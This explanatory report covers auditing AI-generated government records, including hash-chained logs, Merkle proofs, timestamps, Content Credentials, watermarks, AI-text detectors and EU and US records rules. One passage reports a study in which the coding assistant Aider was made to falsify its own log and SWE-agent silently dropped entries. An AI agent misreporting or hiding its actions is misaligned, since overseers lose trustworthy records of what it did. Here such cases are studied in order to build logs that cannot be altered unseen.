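The National Archives of Australia asks for much less. If an agency accepts AI content as a final record and nobody has reviewed it for accuracy, the metadata should show that it is AI-generated. For a meeting transcript that goes straight into the records system, this means a few words in the title or "notes" field to indicate that it is AI-produced and unconfirmed.

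A note like that doesn't record which model ran or what input it received, and an investigator couldn't use it to search for the output of one faulty release. But it takes seconds to write and anyone can understand it. A note in the title is also likely to survive a move to new software that drops more obscure fields. Readers can see from it that nobody has checked the transcript, which is the most important thing for them to know about it.

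The weakness is that the letters that most need a warning may be those that somebody reviewed badly, and these can go out without one. The caseworker in the housing case edited the refusal and clicked "approve", so the office would probably have treated it as reviewed and left the note off.

Asking staff for more detail soon takes up a lot of their time. If one AI session in ten contributes to a record, the organisation with 10,000 staff and 560,000 sessions a month would have 56,000 records to describe each month. Spending three minutes on a form for each record would take 2,800 hours a month, the work of 21 full-time employees. A ten-second note would take about 156 hours, or slightly more than one employee. Some answers on the forms would probably also be wrong, since people in a hurry pick the first option on the list.

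Most of the detail doesn't have to come from staff:

| Information | Can software record it? |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and time | Yes, from the model call |
| Prompt, retrieved documents and output | Yes, if the tool stores the text |
| Who edited and who approved | Yes, as logins |
| Link between the draft and the final record | Yes within one system; pasting the text elsewhere breaks it |
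| Whether the final text is a revision of the draft | Partly; comparing the wording can miss a borrowed figure |
| Which procedure applied | Yes, if someone links it to the tool once |
| Why staff used AI | No |
| Whether anyone verified the content | No, though software can log signs of it |

The link between the draft and the final record deserves the most attention from software buyers. Some assistants can't export prompts, and under the Australian guidance, users are then expected to copy by hand any prompts the agency needs to keep. Employees with heavy caseloads are likely to skip that step.

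Documenting procedures takes little work because one description can serve thousands of records. The ministry could write one page on how analysts should check AI drafts, and the drafting tool could link every note to the version of the page in force that day.

The Australian note could be automatic as well. When a tool saves AI text as a record, it could add "AI-generated, unconfirmed" to the title by default, and a reviewer could remove the words after checking the record. A reviewer who forgot to remove them would leave a warning on an accurate record, which is less harmful than leaving one off a bad record. Some reviewers would delete the words without checking anything, but the system could log who deleted them and when.

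## Making later alteration of the log detectable

A log of who removed a warning label, and when, is good evidence only if nobody has edited the log since. The organisation that keeps the log can usually edit it, because its administrators run the database, and it may have a motive to do so once a complaint arrives. In the housing case, the manager who bought the letter tool might want the caseworker to take the blame. If the manager changed the model's £1,740 to £1,450 in the log, it would look as if the model had calculated the income correctly and the caseworker had altered it.

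An investigator probably wouldn't notice such a change by reading the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made one careful change to each of 115 logs from AI coding agents, and showed people the altered and original versions separately. Three people read each log. By majority vote, they identified only 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The best AI model in the same test caught about half of the altered logs.

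An honest office has the opposite problem because it can't prove that it hasn't altered its log. Letting an outsider check the log without relying on the office's word would solve both problems.

### The hash chain

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

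In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed it in 1991 as a way to date digital documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, computes each row's hash from the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's contents.

Real hashes are too long to check by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

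| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caseworker 417 asks for a draft | 0 × 31 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2. Model gives the average income as £1,740 | 417 × 31 + 1,740 = 14,667 | 667 |
| 3. Caseworker approves the letter at 1051 | 667 × 31 + 1,051 = 21,728 | 728 |

The manager now changes the second entry to £1,450. An investigator who repeats the calculation gets 417 × 31 + 1,450 = 14,377, so the hash should be 377. The log still has 667, and the check fails. If the manager replaces 667 with 377, the third entry comes to 377 × 31 + 1,051 = 12,738, which gives 738 instead of 728, and the check fails there. (The toy rule is easy to cheat. An income of £2,740 also gives 667, for example. Finding a match like that for SHA-256 is out of reach.)

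But the manager can replace 728 with 738 as well. All three hashes are then correct, and an investigator who has only the log can't tell that it was altered. A program could do the same to a million entries in under a minute. The chain can therefore reveal changes made by its owner only if someone else kept a copy of the 728.

### Proving one entry without revealing the others

The last hash in a chain covers the whole log, but checking one entry against it means working through every later entry. That is slow, and it could expose other claimants' files to the lawyer for Ms Hall, the claimant in the housing case.

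A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top hash, or *root*, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use a tree of seven entries as their example:

```
               root
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \      /   \
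        g     h    i     j
       / \   / \  / \    |
      a   b c  d  e  f   |
      |   | |  |  |  |   |
      1   2 3  4  5  6   7
```

Suppose entry 4 is Ms Hall's. To prove that it is in the log without revealing anyone else's entry, the office gives her lawyer the entry and three hashes, c, g and l. This is an *inclusion proof*. The lawyer hashes the entry to get d, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h to get k, and combines k with l to get the root. If the result matches the root that an outsider holds, the log contained the entry exactly as the lawyer received it.

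Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The organisation with 10,000 staff would produce 33.6 million entries a year from 6.72 million sessions. A proof for one year's log would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has been extended without changing its earlier entries. Suppose an auditor received the root k when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The office supplies l, the hash covering the three newer entries, and the auditor combines it with k. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

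### Lodging the root with an outsider

A root is easy to share because it is only 32 bytes long and contains no readable text. The office could email it to its auditor every evening. If someone later changed an entry made before that email, the recomputed root would not match the auditor's copy. Entries written since the last email could still be altered without detection, so a busier or riskier system should send its root more often.

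A *timestamp authority* offers this as a formal service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. The office sends only a hash, so the authority never sees the log itself. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, then applies a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

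The timestamp proves that the root existed by a certain time, but not that it was the office's only root. The authority doesn't put the customer's name on the timestamp. An office could therefore keep a genuine log and a doctored one, have both timestamped every evening, and produce whichever suited it when a complaint came.

A public *transparency log* makes that trick visible because it publishes every root the office lodges, so two for the same evening would stand out. The model is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates websites use to prove their identity so that site owners can spot any issued without their knowledge. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Laurie and colleagues note that the same method would work for any kind of data. They also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different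 people, so users have to either trust the operator or compare what they have seen.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, lodged their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten positions, and tested how often each layer of protection caught it:

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with roots lodged outside |
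|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. In the first three rows, the forger left the stored hashes alone. The bottom row is closest to what a determined owner would do, and only the outside copy revealed that change.

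Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth the trouble when the two sides in a dispute have never agreed on a neutral party. A benefits office usually already has a public auditor, so an email to the auditor or a timestamp would be enough to make later changes to the log detectable.

### What it costs

Hash chaining takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026), software for recording AI-assisted work, took 93 times as long to add an entry to a hash chain as to a plain list, but it still added about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. At that rate, chaining the large organisation's 33.6 million entries would take less than 13 minutes.

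Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Recording a root after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network and would have cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Both figures combine measured usage with assumed prices. At the lower rate, recording one root an hour would cost about $20 a year.

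So cost doesn't explain why logs that reveal later alteration are rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it does not show whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding assistant, and then made Aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs because Aider made these changes before it computed the hashes.

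Entries can also go missing without bad intent. SWE-agent, another coding program in the study, accepted only one action per reply from the model. When a reply contained several, the program rejected it and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. These or similar gaps appeared in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, and the logs looked complete.

Sequence numbers expose some gaps. If the letter tool numbers every call before sending it, and the log jumps from 5,002 to 5,004, the entry for call 5,003 is missing. Someone who deleted an entry could renumber the rest, but that would change all the later hashes, and the new root wouldn't match the one the auditor holds. Sequence numbers can't reveal a call that the software never counted.

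To find calls missing from the log, an investigator needs a record that somebody else wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent has a signed, chained log that passes every check. The log lists three emails to outsiders, but the firm's mail server delivered four from the agent's account. Zhao does not conclude that the agent hid one, since a person might have used the same account.

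The obvious second record of model calls is the vendor's. If the vendor bills the benefits office for 5,000 calls in a month and the log has 4,988, then 12 are unaccounted for. Some may be failed requests that the software retried, so the office should find out how large a mismatch is normal. A bill gives only totals, which would still match if someone had deleted one entry and invented another.

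The vendor's server records are better evidence if they list each call with its own ID. The office's log can then be compared with them to find calls missing from the log and entries that may have been invented. Dai and colleagues tested this two-way comparison using a ledger of model traffic that they kept outside the agent software. The comparison exposed all 28 of Aider's falsified logs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. They also retrieved the AI provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger exactly.

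An office can compare its log with the vendor's records only until those records expire, which for OpenAI's ChatGPT compliance log is after 30 days. Calls to the AI from private accounts will be missing from both.

The office's log and the vendor's copy can match and still contain a false input. If the letter tool had sent the model £3,320 for the March payslip instead of £2,320, both would contain the wrong figure, and the error could be found only by checking the payslip in the case system. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic. A separate record of which programs had run, and whether they had failed, showed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

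### Deleting text without breaking the chain

Privacy law or a retention schedule may require an office to delete what a log contains, and deleting an entry breaks a simple chain. If the chain is built from a hash of the text instead of the text itself, the office can delete the text and keep the hash. *aiAuthZ* similarly erases the encrypted text of old rows but leaves the rows in place, so the chain still passes its check. It also adds a new row to record the erasure.

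After such a deletion, the benefits office could still prove that caseworker 0417 called a particular model version at 10:42 about case HS-20931, provided it had kept those fields. It could not show what the draft contained. But if Ms Hall's lawyer had a copy of the draft, hashing it would show whether it was genuine. The copy would have to be exact, since one extra space changes the hash.

If deleted text was short, keeping its hash can let someone recover it. Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone who has it can guess the text, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. If a field held only "approve" or "refuse", two guesses are enough. If it held a monthly income in whole pounds below £10,000, a laptop can try all 10,000 possibilities in less than a second.

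The usual remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the software adds to the text before hashing and deletes when it deletes the text. Without the salt, it is practically impossible to identify the text by hashing guesses. But Ms Hall's lawyer couldn't check a copy of the draft against the hash either, unless the office had handed over the salt with it.

Some systems encrypt the text and destroy the key when the text is due for deletion. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying only the event's key doesn't make the text permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

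### Renewing signatures and timestamps

A record may have to outlast the cryptography that protects it. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, point out that archives must sometimes keep signed data for 30 years or more. In that time the algorithms behind a signature may weaken, and someone could then forge a timestamp dated 2026. An archive has to act before that happens, and it can do so in two ways.

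If the signature method is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one that covers it, signed with a stronger method. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed while it was still hard to forge. The archive doesn't need to open the records, so this is quick.

If the hash method is weakening, the archive has to hash every record again with a better one and have the results timestamped. This is much more work, and it can't be done for text that the office has lawfully deleted, because only the old hash is left. If the old method later failed badly enough, someone could construct a different text that matches the old hash, and a surviving copy of the draft would lose much of its value as evidence.

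Renewal may be needed soon. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed US government guidance to make the same switch as soon as possible.

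An archivist can't tell from the announcement whether any particular timestamp is at risk. Hash chains are probably safe, because one of the post-quantum standards is built from hash methods such as SHA-256, and a serious flaw in those methods would have affected that standard too. Older types of signature are a greater concern. An office can have its old timestamps covered by new ones as soon as an authority offers signatures under the new standards, without waiting to learn which algorithms are weak.

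Renewal can't rule out forgeries made before it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else may have found them first. A root that the auditor printed and filed in 2026 would help here, because it doesn't rely on a signature.

### Certifying a log for a US court

In US federal courts, whoever presents a document must first show that it is what they claim it is. For computer records, this often meant paying a technician to testify. Since 1 December 2017, two rules have allowed them to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead, as long as they notify the other side.

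Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers a record "generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result". Joseph's article on the rules gives the entry and exit records of a security system as an example. The log of an AI tool should qualify too. The person who certifies it would be confirming that the logging software accurately records the model's inputs and outputs. The log could therefore be accurate even if the model's figure of £1,740 was wrong.

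Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. According to JD Supra, it applies if the copy has the same hash as the original. An office could therefore export its log, hash the original and the copy, and certify that the hashes match, and nobody would need to bring the server or an expert to court.

A certificate settles only whether the evidence is authentic, so the other side can still argue that it is irrelevant, inadmissible for another reason, or wrong. The matching hashes under Rule 902(14) show only that nothing changed after copying began. If the manager had changed £1,740 to £1,450 the week before, the copy would still match the altered log, but the auditor's copy of the root from the evening of 14 April would show that the log had changed since then.

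## Credentials and watermarks carried in the document

Even a well-protected log stays in the office, so Ms Hall, the housing claimant, has only the letter. Two kinds of mark can travel with a document after it leaves the system that made it. A *Content Credential* is a signed statement about a file's origin and edits, which software attaches to the file. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in the wording itself. If a document has neither, an investigator can still try software that guesses from the style whether a model wrote it.

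### The parts of a Content Credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes the standard for Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the parts. Suppose the benefits office's letter tool saved the refusal as a PDF and attached a credential:

1. The tool writes **assertions**, which are separate statements about the file. One might state that software created the letter at 10:42 on 14 April 2026, and another that the software was ExampleModel.
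2. It adds a **binding**, an assertion that contains a hash of the letter and so ties the statements to this letter and no other.
3. It gathers the assertions into a **claim** and signs the claim with the office's secret key, which produces the **claim signature**.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature together as a **manifest** and stores that in the file.

Ms Hall's lawyer could then open the letter in a program that reads credentials. The program hashes the letter again, compares the result with the binding, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates. If somebody had changed £140 to £40 after the tool signed the letter, the hashes would differ. If somebody had edited the letter in software that supports C2PA, that software would have added a second manifest that refers to the first, so the file would contain a short history of the letter.

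The signature shows who made the statements, but the office could still sign a false one. FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that sets digitisation guidelines, warns in its draft recommendations, *TCR4CAP* (2026), that an attacker with a stolen key can also produce misleading credentials for any file. These credentials pass the standard check until the issuer revokes the certificate.

The credentials that AI companies attach to files contain very little information. Anthropic adds them to files such as PNG, JPG and SVG images. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the credential states only that Claude was involved in producing the file, and it does not identify the user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or convert files, and the result can carry the same mark as something Claude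 wrote from scratch.

### PDFs and plain text

In a PDF, the manifest is an attachment inside the document, and the binding covers the rest of the file. An ordinary PDF reader may not show that the manifest is there.

Plain text has no separate place to store a manifest. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements the three methods for text in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. On a web page, the manifest goes into the page's code. In a program or configuration file, it goes into a comment or a block at the top. For text with no structure, such as a paragraph pasted into an email, software writes the manifest in invisible characters.

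This last method uses the 256 *variation selectors* in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. These invisible characters normally control how software draws the character before them, for example whether a heart is black or coloured. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest can be stored as one selector. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to the housing letter, which has about 1,000 visible ones.

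Unlike an attachment, the invisible characters can survive copying and pasting. But the standard treats them as a last resort, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library for the same job. A paper on the Unicode Consortium's website argues that the method breaks the rules for variation selectors. Some programs remove invisible characters from incoming text for security, and they would delete the credential without anyone noticing.

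An office can also keep the manifest in a separate repository. C2PA guidance allows this, and it suits formats that can't hold a manifest. The lawyer would then have to know that the repository exists.

### What happens when the document moves

Most of the ways a credential gets lost are innocent:

| What someone does | Credential attached to the file | Watermark in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
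| Converts the file or prints it to a new PDF | Usually lost, unless the software supports C2PA | Survives |
| Copies the text into another program | Lost, though invisible characters may survive | Survives |
| Prints the letter and scans it | Lost | Survives if the scanning software reads the words correctly |
| Edits a few words | No longer matches the file | Weakens |
| Translates or rewrites the text | Lost, or no longer matches | Mostly lost |

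FADGI says the most common form of tampering is the complete removal of metadata, typically through screenshots or re-encoding by social media sites. It adds that a missing credential does not necessarily mean the content is fake.

In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. This test is a poor guide to how many credentials survive, because a platform could keep a credential without telling viewers, and a benefits letter travels by email, case system and post rather than through social media. An office could measure the survival rate in its own systems by sending 100 PDFs with credentials through all of them and counting how many still pass the check at the end. FADGI recommends such tests at the highest of its four levels, where an institution has to demonstrate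 that its methods work.

### What archivists want from credentials

Murray and Sternfeld (2026) describe how, by the 2010s, archives and other institutions kept accurate provenance in their own systems but lost it once copies circulated on other platforms. In their words, "repository-centric provenance does not travel well". Their paper, *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is a February 2026 white paper for a group of libraries, archives and museums led by the Library of Congress. In a post of the same title on the library's blog that April, Murray (2026) stresses that the paper is not a how-to manual and takes no position on whether institutions should use AI.

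The white paper recommends that institutions protect provenance at three points: when someone creates an item, when a person or an AI tool alters it, and when a reader opens it. It also recommends research, shared projects, pressure on vendors and open publication of results, and predicts that no single standard will be enough. One of its examples is ARCHANGEL, a British project that stored fingerprints of archival files on a blockchain between 2017 and 2019. The technology worked, but every participating archive needed the staff and equipment to run its part of the system.

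Redaction is a harder problem for credentials. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists it among the group's open questions. If an archive blacks out Ms Hall's name before showing the letter to a historian, the file changes and the office's credential no longer matches it. The archive could sign a new credential for the redacted copy, but the historian would then have to trust that the archive had removed only the name.

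FADGI's draft, published in August 2026, offers three labels. Work is *AI-assisted* if the AI does not change the meaningful content, *AI-modified* if it changes part of an existing source, and *AI-generated* if it produces all or most of the content. The housing refusal would count as AI-generated. If the caseworker had taken only the £1,740 figure from the model, the refusal would probably be labelled AI-assisted or not labelled at all, although the figure would still have decided the claim.

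The draft's advice on evidence is more useful to an investigator. It is that institutions should distinguish between what they have verified, what an identified source asserts, and what nobody can check. Most statements in a credential about AI use belong in the second group.

### A watermark in the choice of words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. A watermark is a pattern left in the choices among them.

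In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software splits the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model generates each token. A secret key and the preceding token determine the split, so it changes constantly and looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A person writing without the key will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts.

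To test a passage, the detector uses the key to recreate each split and counts the green tokens. It then calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of those that are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

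An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector finds 140, z is 40 / 7.07, or 5.7. That is above a threshold of 4, which an unmarked passage would reach by chance only about once in 30,000 times, so the detector reports a watermark.

Suppose that an editor replaces half the passage with new text. The 100 surviving tokens contribute about 70 green ones and the 100 new tokens about 50. The total falls to 120 and z to 2.8, so the detector misses the watermark. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would catch it, but would also flag roughly one unmarked passage in 400. A longer passage makes the watermark easier to detect. With the same mixture, 400 tokens would contain about 240 green ones, which gives a z of 4.

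This calculation assumes that the editor replaced one solid block. Scattered edits do much more damage, because the detector needs the earlier tokens to tell whether the next one was green. Some watermarks depend on several preceding tokens. If a token can be tested only when it and the four before it are unchanged, randomly altering 25% of the tokens leaves only about 24% (0.75⁵) usable. The caseworker's edits to the housing letter, a greeting and one whole sentence, would have barely weakened a watermark.

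### SynthID-Text and its use today

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities and chooses between them in a knockout tournament, rather than favouring a fixed part of the vocabulary. In each round, every candidate gets a score based on the key and the preceding tokens, and the higher score wins. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, the candidates might be "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". Any of them would make sense, but the winner tends to have high scores. A detector with the key adds up the scores over the whole passage and checks whether the total is higher than chance would explain.

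Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini models, although critics have argued that a watermark must make the writing worse because it affects the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the code's drafters and the main AI companies discussed a cut-off and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The housing letter is only just above it, at roughly 270 tokens.

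Google uses SynthID for text, images, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By early December 2026, its list of marked models included all current models and several older ones. For six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if the customer has changed settings such as temperature. That warning would apply to the benefits office's letter tool, which sets the temperature to 0.2, if the tool used one of those six models.

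OpenAI took a narrower approach with its own method, textGrain. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, but that elsewhere the mark is off by default and developers have to turn it on for their own tools. So a letter that an official in Birmingham or Georgia drafts with ChatGPT will normally have no watermark.

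OpenAI's test results, at a target of 1% false positives, are sobering:

| Passage | Share in which the detector finds the watermark |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens on psychology | About 80% |
| 400 tokens on psychology | About 95% |
| After someone changes 25% of the words | 17% |

Detection was also substantially worse for mathematics, where the writer has fewer words to choose from. This is a serious weakness for official records. The most important sentence in the housing letter is the one with the £1,740, and a figure leaves little room for a watermark.

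The investigator also needs access to the detector. Anthropic's detector is open to eligible regulators, police forces, journalists, researchers and some others, while OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Ms Hall's lawyer is in neither group. Each detector recognises only its own company's mark, so a negative result from Anthropic's does not rule out ChatGPT. An investigator in 2036 will also need the company to have kept its 2026 key.

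In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) notes that a credential stored as signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove, whereas a watermark that survives editing can end up on words the model never wrote. Somebody could change "you qualify" to "you do not qualify" in a correct, watermarked letter, and the detector would still report a watermark. Using both helps, but a forger can remove the credential before changing the text.

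### Detectors for unmarked text

None of the text in the football, humanities or Kingsland inquiries would have an OpenAI watermark, because officials produced it before October 2026. The remaining option for such documents is an AI-text detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero, which works without a watermark key by detecting phrasing common across AI models.

Tools for detecting AI-written text have improved. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly attributed 61% of them to AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large collection of texts. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.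 But models have changed since then, and an official letter usually mixes a template, a model's sentences and a caseworker's corrections, which makes it harder to classify than a text with one author.

Even a good detector is risky to use on a single document. Suppose an office sent 10,000 letters and a model wrote 200 of them. A detector that catches 80% of AI letters and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 160 letters by the model and 98 by people, so people would have written 38% of the 258 flagged letters. The Decoder (2024) reports that OpenAI held back its own text watermarking tool partly because even a low error rate adds up over a large volume of text, and partly because the tool might unfairly affect non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

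The same results can give a good estimate for the whole batch. The office expects false positives from about 1% of letters, so it subtracts 1 percentage point from the 2.58% that the detector flagged. It then divides the remaining 1.58% by 79%, the difference between the two detection rates. This gives the correct total of 2%, or 200 letters, though it doesn't identify which 200. Liang and colleagues used a related method, based on word frequency, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They estimated that by late 2024 models had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

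Such estimates depend on knowing the detector's error rates for the documents being checked. A benefits office could measure the false positive rate on letters from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It would also have to allow for templates, because if a manager used a model once to write a standard refusal, the detector might flag all nine thousand letters based on it.

### What EU law requires

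Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as AI-generated in a way machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. It also requires organisations that use AI to visibly label deepfakes and AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The labelling duty does not apply to text that has undergone human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*. For this exemption, the Act also requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility for the publication. A European city could therefore omit the label from an AI-drafted by-law that an official had read before publication. A letter to one claimant needs no label in any case, because it isn't published to inform the public.

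The exemption applies to the visible label but not to the machine-readable mark, so a reviewed by-law may still contain a watermark. Providers have a separate exemption for AI that only assists with standard editing. The Act doesn't define assistance, but Puccetti suggests it might cover some cases of standard editing and grammar correction in human-written text.

The dates are as follows:

- **10 June 2026**: the Commission published its code of practice. European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as a voluntary set of practical steps for meeting the legal duties. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and TechWyse's *Anthropic Embeds Invisible Watermarks in All Claude Text* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.
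- **2 August 2026**: both duties took effect.
- **2 December 2026**: the transition period for marking ended for systems that were on the market before August, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.
- **2 February 2027**: under the code, signatories' watermark detectors have to work with one another, PPC Land reports.

Providers don't have to mark older output, but PPC Land notes that the labelling duty can apply to text generated before August if an organisation publishes it later.

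The February deadline could help investigators most, because they often don't know which company's model to ask about. Puccetti proposes a central service that would check a text for signed metadata and then send it to every participating company's detector.

### Linking the mark to the log

Measured against the four audit questions, the marks rarely get past the first:

| Audit question | Content Credential | Watermark | AI-text detector |
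|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI take part? | Yes, if the signer is honest and the credential survives | Probably, if the detector finds one | A guess |
| What did it receive and return? | Only if someone includes it | No | No |
| What did people change or check? | Changes, if every program adds a manifest; checks, only as someone's assertion | No | No |
| Did it alter the decision? | No | No | No |

Only a credential can hold the prompt, and only if someone puts it there. C2PA has an assertion for details of AI use, and an office could put the whole prompt in it. This would often be a mistake in a letter to a claimant, because anyone who received the file could read the prompt. It might contain a neighbour's allegation, or a system prompt that sets out how the office looks for fraud.

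The office could instead include the number of the log entry and a salted hash of the prompt. Ms Hall's lawyer would learn nothing confidential from either. But if a court later ordered the office to produce the entry, the lawyer could use the salt to check that it contained the same prompt. This would link the letter to the £1,740 calculation, if the office still had the log.

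## Government records: what must be kept and who can see it

Whether a government office still has the log in 2029 depends on records law, which first determines whether a prompt, draft or log counts as a record. If it does, an approved *retention schedule* sets how long the office must keep records of that class. Freedom of information law determines who outside the office can see the records that remain.

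In August and September 2026, the national archives of the United States and Australia each issued guidance on AI material, starting from opposite premises.

### When AI use creates a US federal record

According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but what an agency does with the material afterwards may. William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent the guidance to agencies on 21 August 2026 with a covering *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*.

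The reason lies in the Federal Records Act, which sets two conditions. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business, and it must have preserved the information or have reason to, because of its value as evidence or for its content. A prompt that an official types at work meets the first condition easily, so most of the argument is about the second. The guidance tells agencies to consider whether they:

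- used the material in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into their systems
- controlled it
- must keep it for some other business or legal reason.

It gives these circumstances no weights and leaves the judgement mainly to each agency. It does give examples:

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used officially | Never saved in an agency system, shared or used |
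| Output | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never acted on |
| Audit trail | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | It merely sits in the AI system, or an employee keeps it as a memory aid |
| Software | The agency wrote it, commissioned it or significantly modified it | A commercial product such as ChatGPT |

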